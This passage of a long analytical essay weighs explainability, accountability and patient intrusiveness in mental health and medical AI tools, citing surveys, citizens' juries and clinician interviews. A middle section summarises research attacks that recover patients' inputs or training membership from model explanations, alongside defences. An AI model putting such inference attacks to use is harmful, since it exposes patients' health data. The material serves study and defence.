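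p × benefit to a patient in crisis > (1 − p) × harm to a patient who is not

At 7%, the benefit has to be more than about 12 times the harm. A phone call easily meets that threshold. If each call takes ten minutes, the clinic spends about 90 hours on calls, or a little over two hours for each patient in crisis it reaches. The other 498 patients lose ten minutes and may feel some worry.

Whether compulsory admission to hospital also passes depends partly on how many deaths it prevents. A life is worth far more than 12 times a few days of freedom, but not every crisis would end in death, and admission does not always prevent a death. If 5% of the 40 patients would have died and admission saves half of them, the clinic would save one life by detaining 538 people, 498 of whom were not heading for a crisis. Some of those 498 could lose their jobs or avoid mental health care afterwards.

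The clinic can also do better by responding in steps. Suppose a clinician phones each flagged patient, recognises 90% of real crises and rules out 90% of false alarms. That leaves 86 patients for a more serious response, 36 of whom are heading for a crisis. The table compares this result with the original flags, and with the same tool used on a group where crises are much more common.

| Situation | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
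|---|---|---|---|
| 50 crises among 10,000 patients | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| The same patients after a phone call | 36 | 50 | 42% |
| 1,000 crises among 10,000 patients | 800 | 450 | 64% |

At 42%, a home visit by a nurse looks reasonable, but detention still requires an in-person assessment. However, the calls also wrongly reassure the clinic about four patients in crisis. The last row shows that a response suited to a high-risk group may be far too intrusive for other groups, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

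### A proportionality rule

These cases support a rule of proportionality. A hospital should use the least intrusive option that achieves its purpose, and only if the expected benefit to patients outweighs the intrusion. NHS England applies a version of this rule when it tells trusts to use technology to manage safety risks only if it is "proportionate to the need".

One reason for the rule is that monitoring burdens many more patients than it may help. In the clinic example, all 10,000 patients give up their data and 498 are wrongly flagged, while 40 may benefit from a flag. Another reason is that many psychiatric patients cannot opt out of a tool they dislike.

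The rule has to be applied patient by patient. A patient who sleeps badly and hates the hourly torch checks may prefer a camera, while one who believes strangers are spying on her may prefer the torch. Kostick-Quenet proposes that patients, caregivers and clinicians agree beforehand on a plan covering what a tool will monitor, who will see the results and when, what level of warning should trigger a response, and what to do if the data contradict the patient's account. This is a promising way to apply the rule, but the study did not test whether such plans improve care.

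The main objection to caution about intruding is that the 10 patients whom the tool misses may suffer lasting harm or die, and nobody can ask them afterwards whether they would have put up with more monitoring. On this view, a clinic should accept many needless intrusions to prevent one death.

Missed crises do belong in the calculation, as the objection says. Suppose the clinic lowers its threshold, so that sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 85%. The tool now catches 45 crises instead of 40, but wrongly flags about 1,490 patients instead of 498, or about 200 more false flags for each extra crisis caught. That may be well worth it if the response is a friendly text message, but almost certainly not if it is a visit from the police. A clinic with a gentler response can therefore accept more false flags and catch more crises.

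A more intrusive tool can also lead to more missed crises. If a fifth of the patients heading for a crisis turned off the app because they feared what a flag would lead to, the original tool would catch 32 crises instead of 40. Staff may also check on patients in person less often because they rely on a camera, as campaigners say has happened with Oxevision.

Nobody yet knows whether the bedroom cameras do more good than harm. If the 44% reduction in self-harm is real, removing them could lead to more injuries. If it is not, thousands of patients are being filmed in their bedrooms for no benefit. An independent trial among patients who consent would help settle the question. Until then, a trust has little justification for filming someone who has the capacity to refuse and does so.

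## Where the requirements conflict

Limiting intrusiveness can weaken accountability. If an NHS trust turns off the camera in a patient's bedroom, it intrudes less on her, but if she is injured that night, it has no recording to show when staff reached her. Explainability can also conflict with both accountability and limiting intrusiveness.

Some conflicts are unavoidable, while others come from the limits of current methods or from a shortage of money and staff. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* (2024) gives an example of an unavoidable one. If depression is more common in women than in men, an algorithm that detects it cannot ordinarily have the same sensitivity and specificity for both sexes and also give the same result to everyone with the same estimated risk. The article also describes a conflict that more money would resolve, in which developers can afford either a larger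 set of records or one that represents men and women equally, but not both.

### Better reasons can require more observation

In the earlier invented example, a relapse-sensing app flagged a patient for staying at home and being awake at night. Even if those were the model's real reasons, her psychiatrist could not tell from them whether she was becoming ill or caring for a newborn. The app would need more data to tell the difference by itself, perhaps her messages, her calendar or sound from her bedroom.

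Instead of adding a sensor, the psychiatrist could phone the patient, who would decide what to reveal. The conflict is therefore mostly about money and staff, because a clinic that cannot pay for calls has a reason to buy more sensors. The conflict is harder to avoid if the patient does not answer, which may happen once a relapse has begun.

Explanations also take time to read. Reading the reasons for 500 flags, at two minutes each, takes a clinician almost 17 hours. The clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025) generally welcomed AI tools but worried about how the tools would fit into their workflow.

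Tiered explanations can reduce the burden. The psychiatrist might first see one line, such as "at home for six days, sleeping less", and open a chart only if she needs it. Investigators could have access to the full record. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues explain in *Accountable AI for Healthcare IoT Systems* that an explanation should be true to the system and leave out nothing important, but that the more it includes, the harder it is to understand. A psychiatrist who reads only the first line might not learn that the phone was switched off for two of the six days.

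### What an explanation gives away

An explanation of why a patient was flagged has to reveal something about the patient. If it mentions three nights away from home, a receptionist who opens it learns this too. The clinic can limit the disclosure by showing most staff only "change in routine" and reserving the details for the psychiatrist.

Numbers can reveal facts that a report leaves out. In a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, an input's Shapley value, or share of the credit for the output, is:

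credit = weight × (patient's value − reference value)

Suppose an app's risk score falls by 4 points for each hour of sleep, and the reference value is 7 hours. The report shows that sleep added 12 points to a patient's score but doesn't state how long she slept. Anyone who knows the 4-point weight and the 7-hour reference value can work out that she slept 4 hours, because −4 × (4 − 7) = 12. An outsider who can submit invented records to the app could learn both numbers by submitting two.

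Complex models make it harder to infer a person's inputs from an explanation, but do not prevent it. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) attacked explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted 100 records of their own, studied the credits the tools returned, and used them to estimate another person's inputs from that person's credits. When they also had a set of similar records to learn from, their estimates were off by 10% on average. Without that set, they still recovered at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. An attacker must first obtain the person's explanation, for example from a leaked file, so a clinic should guard explanations as carefully as medical records.

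Leaving a sensitive fact out of a model's inputs may not keep it private. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, explanations helped reveal people's race or sex even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs were correlated with it.

People whose records trained the model are also at risk. An attacker who discovers that someone's record helped train a schizophrenia model may have learned that person's diagnosis. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that some common explanations leak a significant amount of information about whether a record was used in training. In a later experiment with brain recordings, which Oksuz and colleagues include in their review, attackers judged this correctly 58% of the time without explanations and 77% of the time with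 explanations that showed what change would have altered the output.

Better methods can reduce this kind of leakage. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) cut it by between 46.5% and 95% by adding noise to explanations, limiting extreme values and hiding some detail. The explanations lost no more than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But the tests used pictures of everyday objects and traffic signs instead of health records, and measured only the risk to people in the training data. A patient who receives an explanation needs separate protection. Oksuz and colleagues found much less research on data that arrive in sequence, such as a phone's sensor readings, so the risk for relapse sensing is uncertain.

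### Records that expose the patient

To find out why an app missed a patient's relapse, an investigator needs the readings it received in the preceding weeks. Those readings also show where the patient went and when she slept. Deleting them protects her privacy but destroys some of the best evidence about the error. Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because a proper investigation requires some record of what happened, but developers can choose how much data to keep and who can see it.

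One option is for the patient's phone to convert her location readings into a daily figure for hours spent at home and send the clinic only that figure and any flags. The phone could keep the detailed readings encrypted for 90 days, in case she and an independent reviewer need to open them after an incident.

This design uses battery power and storage, and Bagave and colleagues warn that accountability functions can put extra load on small devices. The evidence also disappears if she loses the phone. If she dies, someone else needs the authority to open the readings.

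Human review is intrusive too, because a reviewer has to read what patients wrote or see where they went. Reviewing a random sample exposes fewer patients but can miss a fault. Suppose a service has 10,000 case records, each from a different patient, and 10 contain the same dangerous fault. The chance that a sample includes at least one of the 10 is about:

1 − (1 − share reviewed)^10

| Share reviewed | Patients exposed | Chance of including a faulty case |
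|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 40% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 89% |

Even then, the reviewer has to recognise the fault. The service could improve its chances of finding faults by also reviewing every case that led to a complaint or an unexpected hospital stay, which would expose relatively few additional patients. Paying for more reviewers would also help but would not make the review less intrusive.

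### How a displayed reason can shift blame

Suppose the psychiatrist changes a patient's medicine because the relapse app shows a red flag, and the flag is wrong. If the app showed only the flag, she can say that it gave her nothing to question. If it also displayed "awake at night, staying at home", an investigator may say that she saw the reasons and should have challenged them, and the developer can say that it disclosed what the model had found.

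The experiments discussed earlier provide little evidence that showing clinicians a tool's reasons helps them reject wrong outputs. Displaying reasons can therefore make the psychiatrist look more responsible for a harm without making her much better able to prevent it. Some of that added responsibility may still be fair if the reasons plainly did not fit the patient and she had time to notice.

A similar shift can occur when a tool gives a risk score instead of a yes-or-no result. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* notes that a score leaves the clinician more room to decide. It also gives the clinician more decisions to justify.

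Organisations can reduce this conflict because it comes mainly from how they assign duties. A hospital and a developer can agree in advance that the developer remains accountable for a wrong output even if the tool displayed a reason for it. The hospital can also record how long the clinician had to respond and how many other flags were waiting. However, the developer may charge more for accepting this duty, and these records would involve monitoring staff more closely.

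### Speed removes the chance to check

A closed-loop system spares the patient constant interruption because nobody reviews each action. But this also means nobody can check the system's reason before it acts. The conflict is unavoidable for any single action, since the system either waits for a person to review it or acts without review.

Relapse sensing mostly avoids this conflict because a clinician usually has days to consider a flag. A clinic could introduce it by letting the app message a patient's family as soon as a flag appeared. Help might arrive sooner, but the message would go out before anyone could ask the patient whether something else, such as having a newborn, explained the flag.

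When a system has to act too quickly for a person to approve each action, people can set limits on it beforehand and review samples of its actions afterwards. But a limit can block an action the patient needs, and a review can stop an error from recurring but cannot undo the original one.

### Closed-loop brain stimulation

Several of these conflicts arise together in deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease. Clinicians choose the settings in the conventional version, whereas a closed-loop version measures brain activity and adjusts the pulses automatically.

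For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about what they wanted this technology to explain. Thirteen were neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists.

Nine of the clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Only three spontaneously expressed interest in formal explanation methods, such as a ranking of inputs. Six acknowledged that the models were opaque but were still open to using them. Some compared them with conventional deep brain stimulation, which often helps patients although nobody fully understands how.

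The clinicians cared more about what went into the system and what it did to the patient:

- Four doubted that training data could capture the full range of symptoms, which vary widely in Parkinson's disease.
- Three wanted access to the raw data behind the AI's decisions, and one of the clinicians wanted it "without any time delay".
- Four said that brain signals alone were not enough, and recommended adding data from wearable sensors, videos of movement and patients' own reports.
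- Seven wanted clear safety boundaries, for example to prevent a dangerous change in stimulation while a patient was driving.

These clinicians asked for little explanation of the algorithm, but meeting their other requests could mean observing patients more closely. They wanted the additional data mainly to make the systems work better, but it could also make explanations easier to understand. Most doctors know what high blood pressure means, but few have training in reading electrical activity from inside the brain. A correct statement that a certain brain rhythm triggered more stimulation may therefore tell them little. A video showing that the patient's tremor worsened at the same moment would be easier to interpret, but someone would have to film the patient.

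The study was small and recruited clinicians who had published in the field, some through referrals. Only two participants were women. AI was still rare in these devices, so participants often described what they expected to need. Schopp and colleagues caution that patients may need a different kind of explanation from clinicians, particularly when a device acts on their brain by itself.

#### A proposed design and its costs

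*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding an explanation dashboard to an existing research stimulator. The paper reports that only about 9% of current studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology included any form of explainability. The dashboard would show the patient's brain signals, symptoms and current settings, along with the expected benefits and side effects of a recommended change. The explanation software must not slow the stimulator's response.

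The design would restore some of the checking that is lost when decisions are made quickly, by requiring a clinician to approve the AI's recommendations at routine appointments, especially while the technology is new. This gives the clinician time to consider the reasons for a recommendation, but a patient whose symptoms change the day after an appointment may have to wait for better settings.

The design also calls for recording brain activity around the clock if possible. To protect patients, the system would encrypt the data, restrict access by role and avoid cloud services where it can. Patients could turn sensors off to avoid being observed, but the system would log when they did, because technicians need to know about gaps in the data.

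The rules for recording clinicians' decisions could discourage disagreement. When a clinician agrees with the AI, the software automatically labels the decision "matched". When they disagree, it prompts them to choose from a list of responses, and they can add an explanation. The prompt is meant to encourage feedback and preserve accountability, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A clinician may also worry that an investigator will later use a recorded disagreement against them. The software could also prompt clinicians for reasons in a random sample of agreements, but that would take more of their time. The design is still a proposal, which Schopp and colleagues illustrate with dummy data.

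### How the conflicts change for an insulin pump

For an insulin pump, the main conflict is between speed and human approval. A pump that required approval for every calculation would interrupt its wearer hundreds of times a day. Dose limits and alarms can replace some of those checks, and the wearer and a clinician can later review a few unusual nights. That review takes appointment time and comes too late to prevent the first bad dose.

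Monitoring causes less conflict with an insulin pump than with relapse sensing because the pump cannot work without glucose readings. Explaining a night-time dose more fully might also require a record of meals, exercise and alcohol. The pump's log can suggest when someone eats, but it usually reveals less about their life than a record of their movements would.

Displaying a reason on an insulin pump can shift blame to the wearer. Suppose the screen shows "glucose rising quickly" because of a faulty sensor, and the pump then gives too much insulin. The manufacturer might argue that the wearer should have checked the reading with a blood test. That argument has some force if the wearer saw the message and had symptoms that contradicted it, but none if the wearer was asleep.

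### How the conflicts change for a therapy chatbot

Accountability and limited intrusiveness conflict most strongly in therapy chatbots, because the log that reviewers would have to read is the user's conversation. Bagave and colleagues note that people may share personal stories with chatbots more readily because they think machines do not judge them. If users learn that a stranger may read their conversations, some may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and human review could then make the chatbot less safe for the people the review was supposed to protect.

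Automated screening, which the coaching chatbot described earlier already uses, can reduce the number of conversations people read if clinicians open only the flagged ones. Users would still be observed, and nobody would see the dangers that the screening model missed. Reviewing a small sample of conversations from users who consent could reveal some of those dangers. Removing names would help protect these users, though the details of a person's life can still identify them.

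More explanation would do little to resolve this conflict. A language model's written reasons may not describe how it produced a reply, so it would be hard to justify collecting more personal details to make those reasons sound convincing. Showing users a reason or warning could also shift blame to them. If the chatbot displays a warning that it is not a doctor and then recommends stopping a medicine, the company may argue that the user should have ignored the advice.

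Replies also reach the user too quickly for anyone to review them first. When the screening model detects danger, the service could hold back the reply and bring in a person instead. That would require trained staff at all hours, and someone in crisis might have to wait for them.

### Where the requirements support one another

Designers do not always have to sacrifice one requirement for another. Cinà and colleagues describe explainability as one of several partly interdependent requirements. They argue that clinicians who see the reasons for individual outputs can help detect unanticipated failures. Explanations can also lead developers to discard an implausible model before a trial, which spares patients from taking part.

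In the brain stimulation interviews, one participant recalled a different medical AI project in which a hormone level was a significant predictor. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level merely indicated that a patient was taking a medicine given only to the very sick. Knowing which input mattered allowed the clinician to question the model.

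Explainability can also reduce intrusion. If a global explanation suggests that location hardly affects a relapse app's scores, the developer can retrain the model without it. If the new model works as well, the app can stop tracking where patients go. Accountability can protect privacy too. A log of everyone who opens a patient's data lets the clinic discipline staff who had no reason to look.

The requirements support one another most easily when engineers and auditors study a model as a whole, because they can often do this without exposing the details of one patient's life to many people. Conflicts are more likely when someone wants to explain or investigate a particular patient's case. Before asking patients to accept more monitoring to improve explanations or records, a developer should look for changes that serve several requirements at once, such as removing a sensor the model does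 not need.

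## What the public, patients, clinicians and developers put first

Researchers have asked the public, patients, clinicians and developers what matters most to them in AI health tools, and the answers differ widely. None of the studies below asked people to rank explainability, accountability and limited intrusiveness against one another. The most direct comparisons are between explainability and accuracy, and hardly any participants had to weigh intrusiveness against anything else.

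### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear evidence on a policy question over several days, discuss it and then vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries of 18 people that met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population and had no special knowledge of the subject.

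The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and making decisions about offenders. For each use they chose between an expert system (A), a model that combines many decision trees (B) and a neural network (C).

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below a human expert | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
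| B | Equal to a human expert | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | Better than a human expert | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A full explanation meant that people could trace the system's reasoning from start to finish. A partial explanation meant that they would know which facts mattered but not how those facts mattered.

In the two health cases, jurors thought mainly about what an error would do to the patient. A group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner does not need to know "which order the balls come up". Jurors also pointed out that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. In recruitment, accuracy seemed less important because there may be no single best person for a job. Feedback could also help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, many jurors thought a fair decision needed an explanation.

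In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that offered one. At least ten jurors therefore chose system C for its accuracy even though they considered an explanation important.

Accountability came up only in the health cases. Jurors asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed someone. One juror thought an explanation mattered only when something had gone wrong and an inquiry had begun.

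Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve, so the juries were not full of AI enthusiasts. The organisers set the accuracy levels to create clear choices, not to match real products, and made every option with more explanation less accurate. The votes therefore show what people would choose if they had to give up some accuracy for explanation, but not that hospitals have to make that trade, and they often do not when a system uses tables of patient data.

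The witnesses may also have influenced the results. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from people the decisions would affect.

### Choice experiments in Denmark and Singapore

A Danish survey seems to point the other way. For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six features. Each person made 12 choices, each time picking one of three systems or none of them. This method is called conjoint analysis. Researchers use the choices to give each version of a feature a score, which is higher the more it attracts people, and then work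 out how much each feature counted:

importance of a feature = gap between its best and worst scores / sum of the gaps for all features

For *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the survey and collected answers from 596 adults in Singapore between August and October 2023.

| Feature | Importance in Denmark | Importance in Singapore |
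|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the AI is responsible for the decision | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well someone can explain the AI's advice | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested the AI for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How the AI's performance compares with a doctor's | 6.6% | About 9% |
| Whether the AI handles diagnosis or treatment | 3.0% | About 5% |
| How severe the illnesses are | 1.5% | About 11% |

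The same three features ranked highest in both countries. Responsibility mattered less in Singapore, where the most attractive single option was advice that could be explained as well as a doctor's. Responsibility was still the most important feature there because the gap in appeal between holding a doctor responsible and holding an AI responsible was wider than the gap for any other feature.

The low figure for performance comes from a Danish survey in which every system was at least as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals would not introduce a worse one, and they acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. In Denmark, the gap for performance was about 0.6 and the gaps for all six features added up to about 7.9. If a system much worse than a doctor had widened the performance gap to 3, the formula would have given performance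 a weight of about 29%, without anyone changing their mind. The survey therefore shows that once an AI matches a doctor, further improvement matters less to Danes than having an explanation or a responsible doctor, but not that they care little about whether an AI is right.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. Respondents who wanted the doctor to be responsible may have wanted a person to make the decision, or someone to answer for it afterwards. Only the second is accountability, and the results don't show which they meant.

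Neither survey included privacy or monitoring among the six features, which Ploug and colleagues had drawn from two small focus groups and earlier research. Respondents could not choose a less intrusive system, so intrusiveness is missing from the rankings even though people were worried about it. In separate questions, 72% of the Danes and 87% of the Singaporeans gave one of the two strongest answers when asked whether AI would lead to more data collection and mass surveillance.

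### Patients and mental health care

The clearest evidence on whom people blame for errors comes from *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 American adults in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Despite the title, the respondents came from the general public, although 43% said they had at some point been told they had a mental illness.

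Most respondents (82%) said that when a professional and a computer program work together and an error occurs, the professional is responsible. Another 6% chose the company that made the program, and 4% chose the hospital or clinic that bought it. In a second question, about a doctor who prescribed a medicine because a program had wrongly suggested that a sleep problem might be related to mental health, 82% again blamed the professional.

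These figures probably exaggerate how willing people are to excuse companies. Respondents were asked to select every answer that applied, but the answers to each question total exactly 500, so each person seems to have given only one. Someone who held both the doctor and the company responsible may have named only the doctor.

Benda and colleagues conclude that patients want professionals to make the final decisions. They did not ask respondents this directly, but answers to other questions support it. Between 20% and 32% of respondents were comfortable with AI replacing a professional in tasks such as making a diagnosis or recommending a medicine, compared with 71% for general wellness advice.

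Accuracy and explanation both mattered to these respondents. 77% would be uncomfortable receiving a diagnosis from a program that was right 90% of the time but could not explain its diagnoses. At 98% accuracy, 58% would still be uncomfortable. Some of that discomfort may not have come from the missing explanation, since only 25% were comfortable with an AI telling someone that they had depression, whether or not it gave reasons.

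How much people seemed to care about privacy depended on the question's format. When respondents rated six possible concerns, confidentiality came fifth, with 60% somewhat or very concerned, compared with 87% for inappropriate treatment. But when they answered in their own words, privacy was the most common concern.

Some patients see monitoring as a benefit rather than a threat. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* cites a survey of 1,183 people with chronic illnesses, in which half saw wearable monitors and medical AI as beneficial and 11% saw them as dangerous. It also cites Danish interviews in which ten patients were willing to share their health data if AI supported rather than replaced their family doctor. Neither result shows how people would feel about a tool that tracked them all day to predict a psychiatric relapse.

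### Clinicians

Mental health practitioners object more to AI that makes a diagnosis by itself than to AI in general. For *There is a Place for it*, Alotaibi and Sas (2026) interviewed 18 British counsellors and psychotherapists who were already familiar with AI tools. The practitioners welcomed help with gathering information, tracking symptoms between sessions and adapting treatment, but wanted AI only to support their own judgment in diagnosis. One feared that an automated diagnosis "takes the nuances out of it".

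Twelve of the 18 interviewees worried about how AI tools store and protect personal data, while three asked for a clear rationale for the AI's decisions. Alotaibi and Sas warn that how often a topic came up does not measure its importance, and nobody asked the interviewees to rank their concerns. Each interview also began with a ten-minute presentation that listed privacy as a challenge, which may have prompted some of the answers.

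Some practitioners also wanted tools to collect more data. Four saw value in data on body language, two in voice recordings and one in heart rate. Another liked the idea of clients sharing their journals because it "holds the client a bit more accountable". A client might see this as surveillance. These practitioners talked mostly about keeping data secure rather than collecting less of it.

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from a range of fields, including surgery, radiology and general practice. The clinicians wanted to know how certain each prediction was. About half said, without being asked, that they also wanted to know what data the developers had used and how they had validated the model. Similarly, the brain stimulation specialists cared more about data and safety limits than about the algorithm.

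Röber and colleagues showed the clinicians three kinds of explanation. The clinicians tended to prefer a simple chart of the most influential inputs because they could read it at a glance, but one found such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable". Some thought a model made of readable rules would give them more control in high-stakes decisions, though two warned that a long list of rules would be impractical at the bedside.

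Three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust said it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment. Another said a doctor may trust a device and still feel uneasy about answering for a decision "when it's not your own thought". Because that doctor is accountable for the decision, they have reason to want an explanation even from a reliable tool.

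Both studies were small, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to take part. Neither included a question for clinicians about how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

### Developers of sensing tools

*Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* reports interviews with about 20 developers, most of them from industry. Their tools use phones, cameras and other sensors to detect signs of conditions such as autism, depression and anxiety. Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025) held the interviews between January and August 2023 and drew out four design priorities:

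- Put outputs in context and explain them to both clinicians and patients.
- Fit the tool into clinicians' existing workflow.
- Tailor the tool to its users, but not so closely that it only confirms what they already think.
- Offer new insights while staying close enough to established practice for clinicians to accept them.

Developers therefore emphasised explainability, though partly to get clinicians to use the product. They favoured a short summary that users could expand. One wanted users to be able to ask which variables had contributed most to a recommendation and how certain the algorithm was. Another said data shown to patients should lead to a clear action and not send them searching the internet for answers.

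One developer said that physicians talk about high performance but choose tools that save time. In the developer's experience, physicians will probably adopt a tool that is "not quite as good as a human" if it saves them a lot of time, and probably reject a very accurate one that slows them down. The developer also described physicians who admitted that their own readings were unusual but still wanted the software's output to "look like me". If this one account is typical, the market may reward something quite different from the accuracy that the British jurors chose.

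The four priorities do not include accountability. Developers expected clinicians to interpret the outputs and remain responsible for decisions, and suggested that layered explanations could reduce the risk of liability. Guhan and colleagues report no discussion of what a developer should do after its tool harms a patient, such as investigate the error or pay compensation.

Limiting intrusiveness is not a priority either. One developer spoke of collecting data that clinicians "don't even know that they will want". That could lead to useful discoveries, but it is hard to reconcile with collecting only what a tool needs for its current purpose.

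These omissions do not prove that developers are indifferent. The interviewers asked about privacy, and most developers raised it in the passive sensing interviews described earlier, which seem to have involved the same people. Guhan and colleagues were looking for features that would make a tool useful and acceptable, so their analysis could easily have left out concerns about whether to collect the data at all.

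### Why the answers differ

#### What people had to give up

People ask for explanations more often when they don't have to give up accuracy to get them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to accept lower accuracy in return. The jurors had to choose between accuracy and an explanation, and in the health cases most of them chose accuracy.

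The Danish respondents also faced a trade-off, but a milder one. The method adds up the scores for a system's features and assumes that a higher total makes the system more attractive, so the published scores allow a rough comparison with the juries.

| System | Explanation score | Performance score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a doctor, and as explainable | 1.11 | −0.32 | 0.79 |
| As good as a doctor, but less explainable | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
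| Significantly better than a doctor, with no explanation | −0.84 | 0.27 | −0.57 |

The Danes clearly preferred the first system, which the jurors were not offered. In the juries, the system that was as accurate as a human expert gave only a partial explanation, much like the second system here. The third resembles the neural network that most jurors chose in the health cases. The Danish totals for the second and third systems are almost equal, so the typical respondent would have found it hard to choose between them. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, although the jurors still favoured accuracy much more strongly.

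#### What was at stake

The jurors had five days to think about specific emergencies, whereas the Danish respondents filled in a questionnaire that described diseases only as "less severe" or "very severe" and performance only as "equally good", "somewhat better" or "significantly better". It is easier to care about accuracy when the alternative is a missed stroke than when performance is described in such general terms.

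Mental health raises different concerns. The American respondents and the British practitioners both worried about losing human connection, which greater accuracy would not restore. A patient with depression, for example, may expect a diagnosis to be based on a conversation with someone who understands them.

#### Who bears the consequences

Each group also tends to notice the failures that would affect it most. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that patients are used to relying on someone else's decision, whereas an unexplained system changes the doctor's role. A doctor may also have to justify the decision to the patient and answer for it if it is wrong. A developer's product fails if clinicians do not use it, which may explain why developers rank workflow so high.

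### What preferences can and cannot settle

Preferences should carry most weight when the decision concerns a person's own life. A patient who does not want an app to record her location needs no further reason to refuse, even if most people in a survey accept tracking. Likewise, a patient who wants a detailed explanation should get one, even if 31 of 36 jurors would have gone without it.

When a health service has to make one decision for everyone, such as which stroke system to buy, the considered view of a representative group is a good reason to choose one acceptable option over another. Van der Veer and colleagues use the jury results to argue against a law that would always entitle people to an explanation of an AI's decision. The votes support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that patients in general can do without explanations, because the juries considered only two medical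 decisions, neither about mental health.

Some jurors wanted explanations because they expected them to help people find and correct bias. Experiments, not preferences, have to establish whether they do, and those discussed earlier found little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs. People who learned this might put less weight on explanations, or might still want them for other reasons. For instance, the jurors who chose partial explanations in the stroke case hoped that knowing more would help patients avoid a second stroke. A doctor could meet that need by discussing the patient's blood pressure and smoking, even if nobody could explain how the software had read the scan.

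Four in five Americans in the survey held the professional responsible for an error made with an AI tool. Whether that is fair depends on how much control and knowledge the professional had, not on how many people agree.

The people with the most at stake are also largely missing from this research. None of these studies set out to recruit people with schizophrenia, whose movements and sleep a relapse-sensing app would record. The views of the general public, therapists and developers are a poor substitute for theirs, particularly on how much monitoring is too much.

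## How a design team can set priorities

The team building a tool has to decide how much of one requirement to give up for another, because no survey of preferences can determine which design is right for a particular clinic. The team can set minimum levels that every design must meet, rank the requirements strictly, or give each design a weighted score. Two teams that agree on all the facts may still choose different designs because they use different methods.

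### Three designs for one clinic

Suppose a clinic wants earlier warning that patients with schizophrenia are heading for a relapse. Its team is considering three designs:

- **Questionnaire:** patients answer a few questions every week, and a clinician sees a simple score.
- **Sensing with an alert:** an app continuously records movement and sleep, and a model alerts a clinician, who decides what to do.
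- **Automatic treatment:** the app records the same data, but the software changes the patient's medicine without waiting for a clinician.

The team scores each design out of 10. The scores here are invented. Higher is always better, so a high score for low intrusiveness means the design intrudes little.

| Design | Benefit | Explainability | Accountability | Low intrusiveness | Total with equal weights | Total with benefit counted eight times |
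|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 65 |
| Sensing with an alert | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 22 | 71 |
| Automatic treatment | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 73 |

### Minimum levels

A minimum level rules out any design that falls below it, however well the design does otherwise. If the team requires at least 5 for accountability, that rules out automatic treatment. The main strength of this method is that it stops the team from trading away something essential. For example, preventing a few more relapses cannot make up for having nobody to answer for an overdose.

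The main weakness of a minimum is its sharp cutoff. If the minimum is 5, a design that scores 4 fails and one that scores 5 passes, even if both scores are little more than guesses. Minimums can also leave the team with several designs or none. The accountability minimum leaves two designs, with no reason to prefer either. A minimum of 5 in every column leaves only the questionnaire, and raising the minimum for benefit to 6 then eliminates that too.

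Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, sort the requirements for medical AI into those a system must, should or could meet. The "must" requirements include leaving the final decision to a clinician and defining everyone's role during development. Remedies and compensation after harm are only a "should", and letting patients consent to their clinician's use of the AI is only a "could". Many patients would disagree with that order. Taken literally, the rule about final decisions would also ban closed-loop insulin pumps, even though the framework's description of treatment includes automated decisions that go straight to the patient.

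### A strict ranking

With a strict ranking, the team puts the requirements in order and compares the designs on the first one. It looks at the second only to break a tie. This method is simple and makes the team's first priority obvious.

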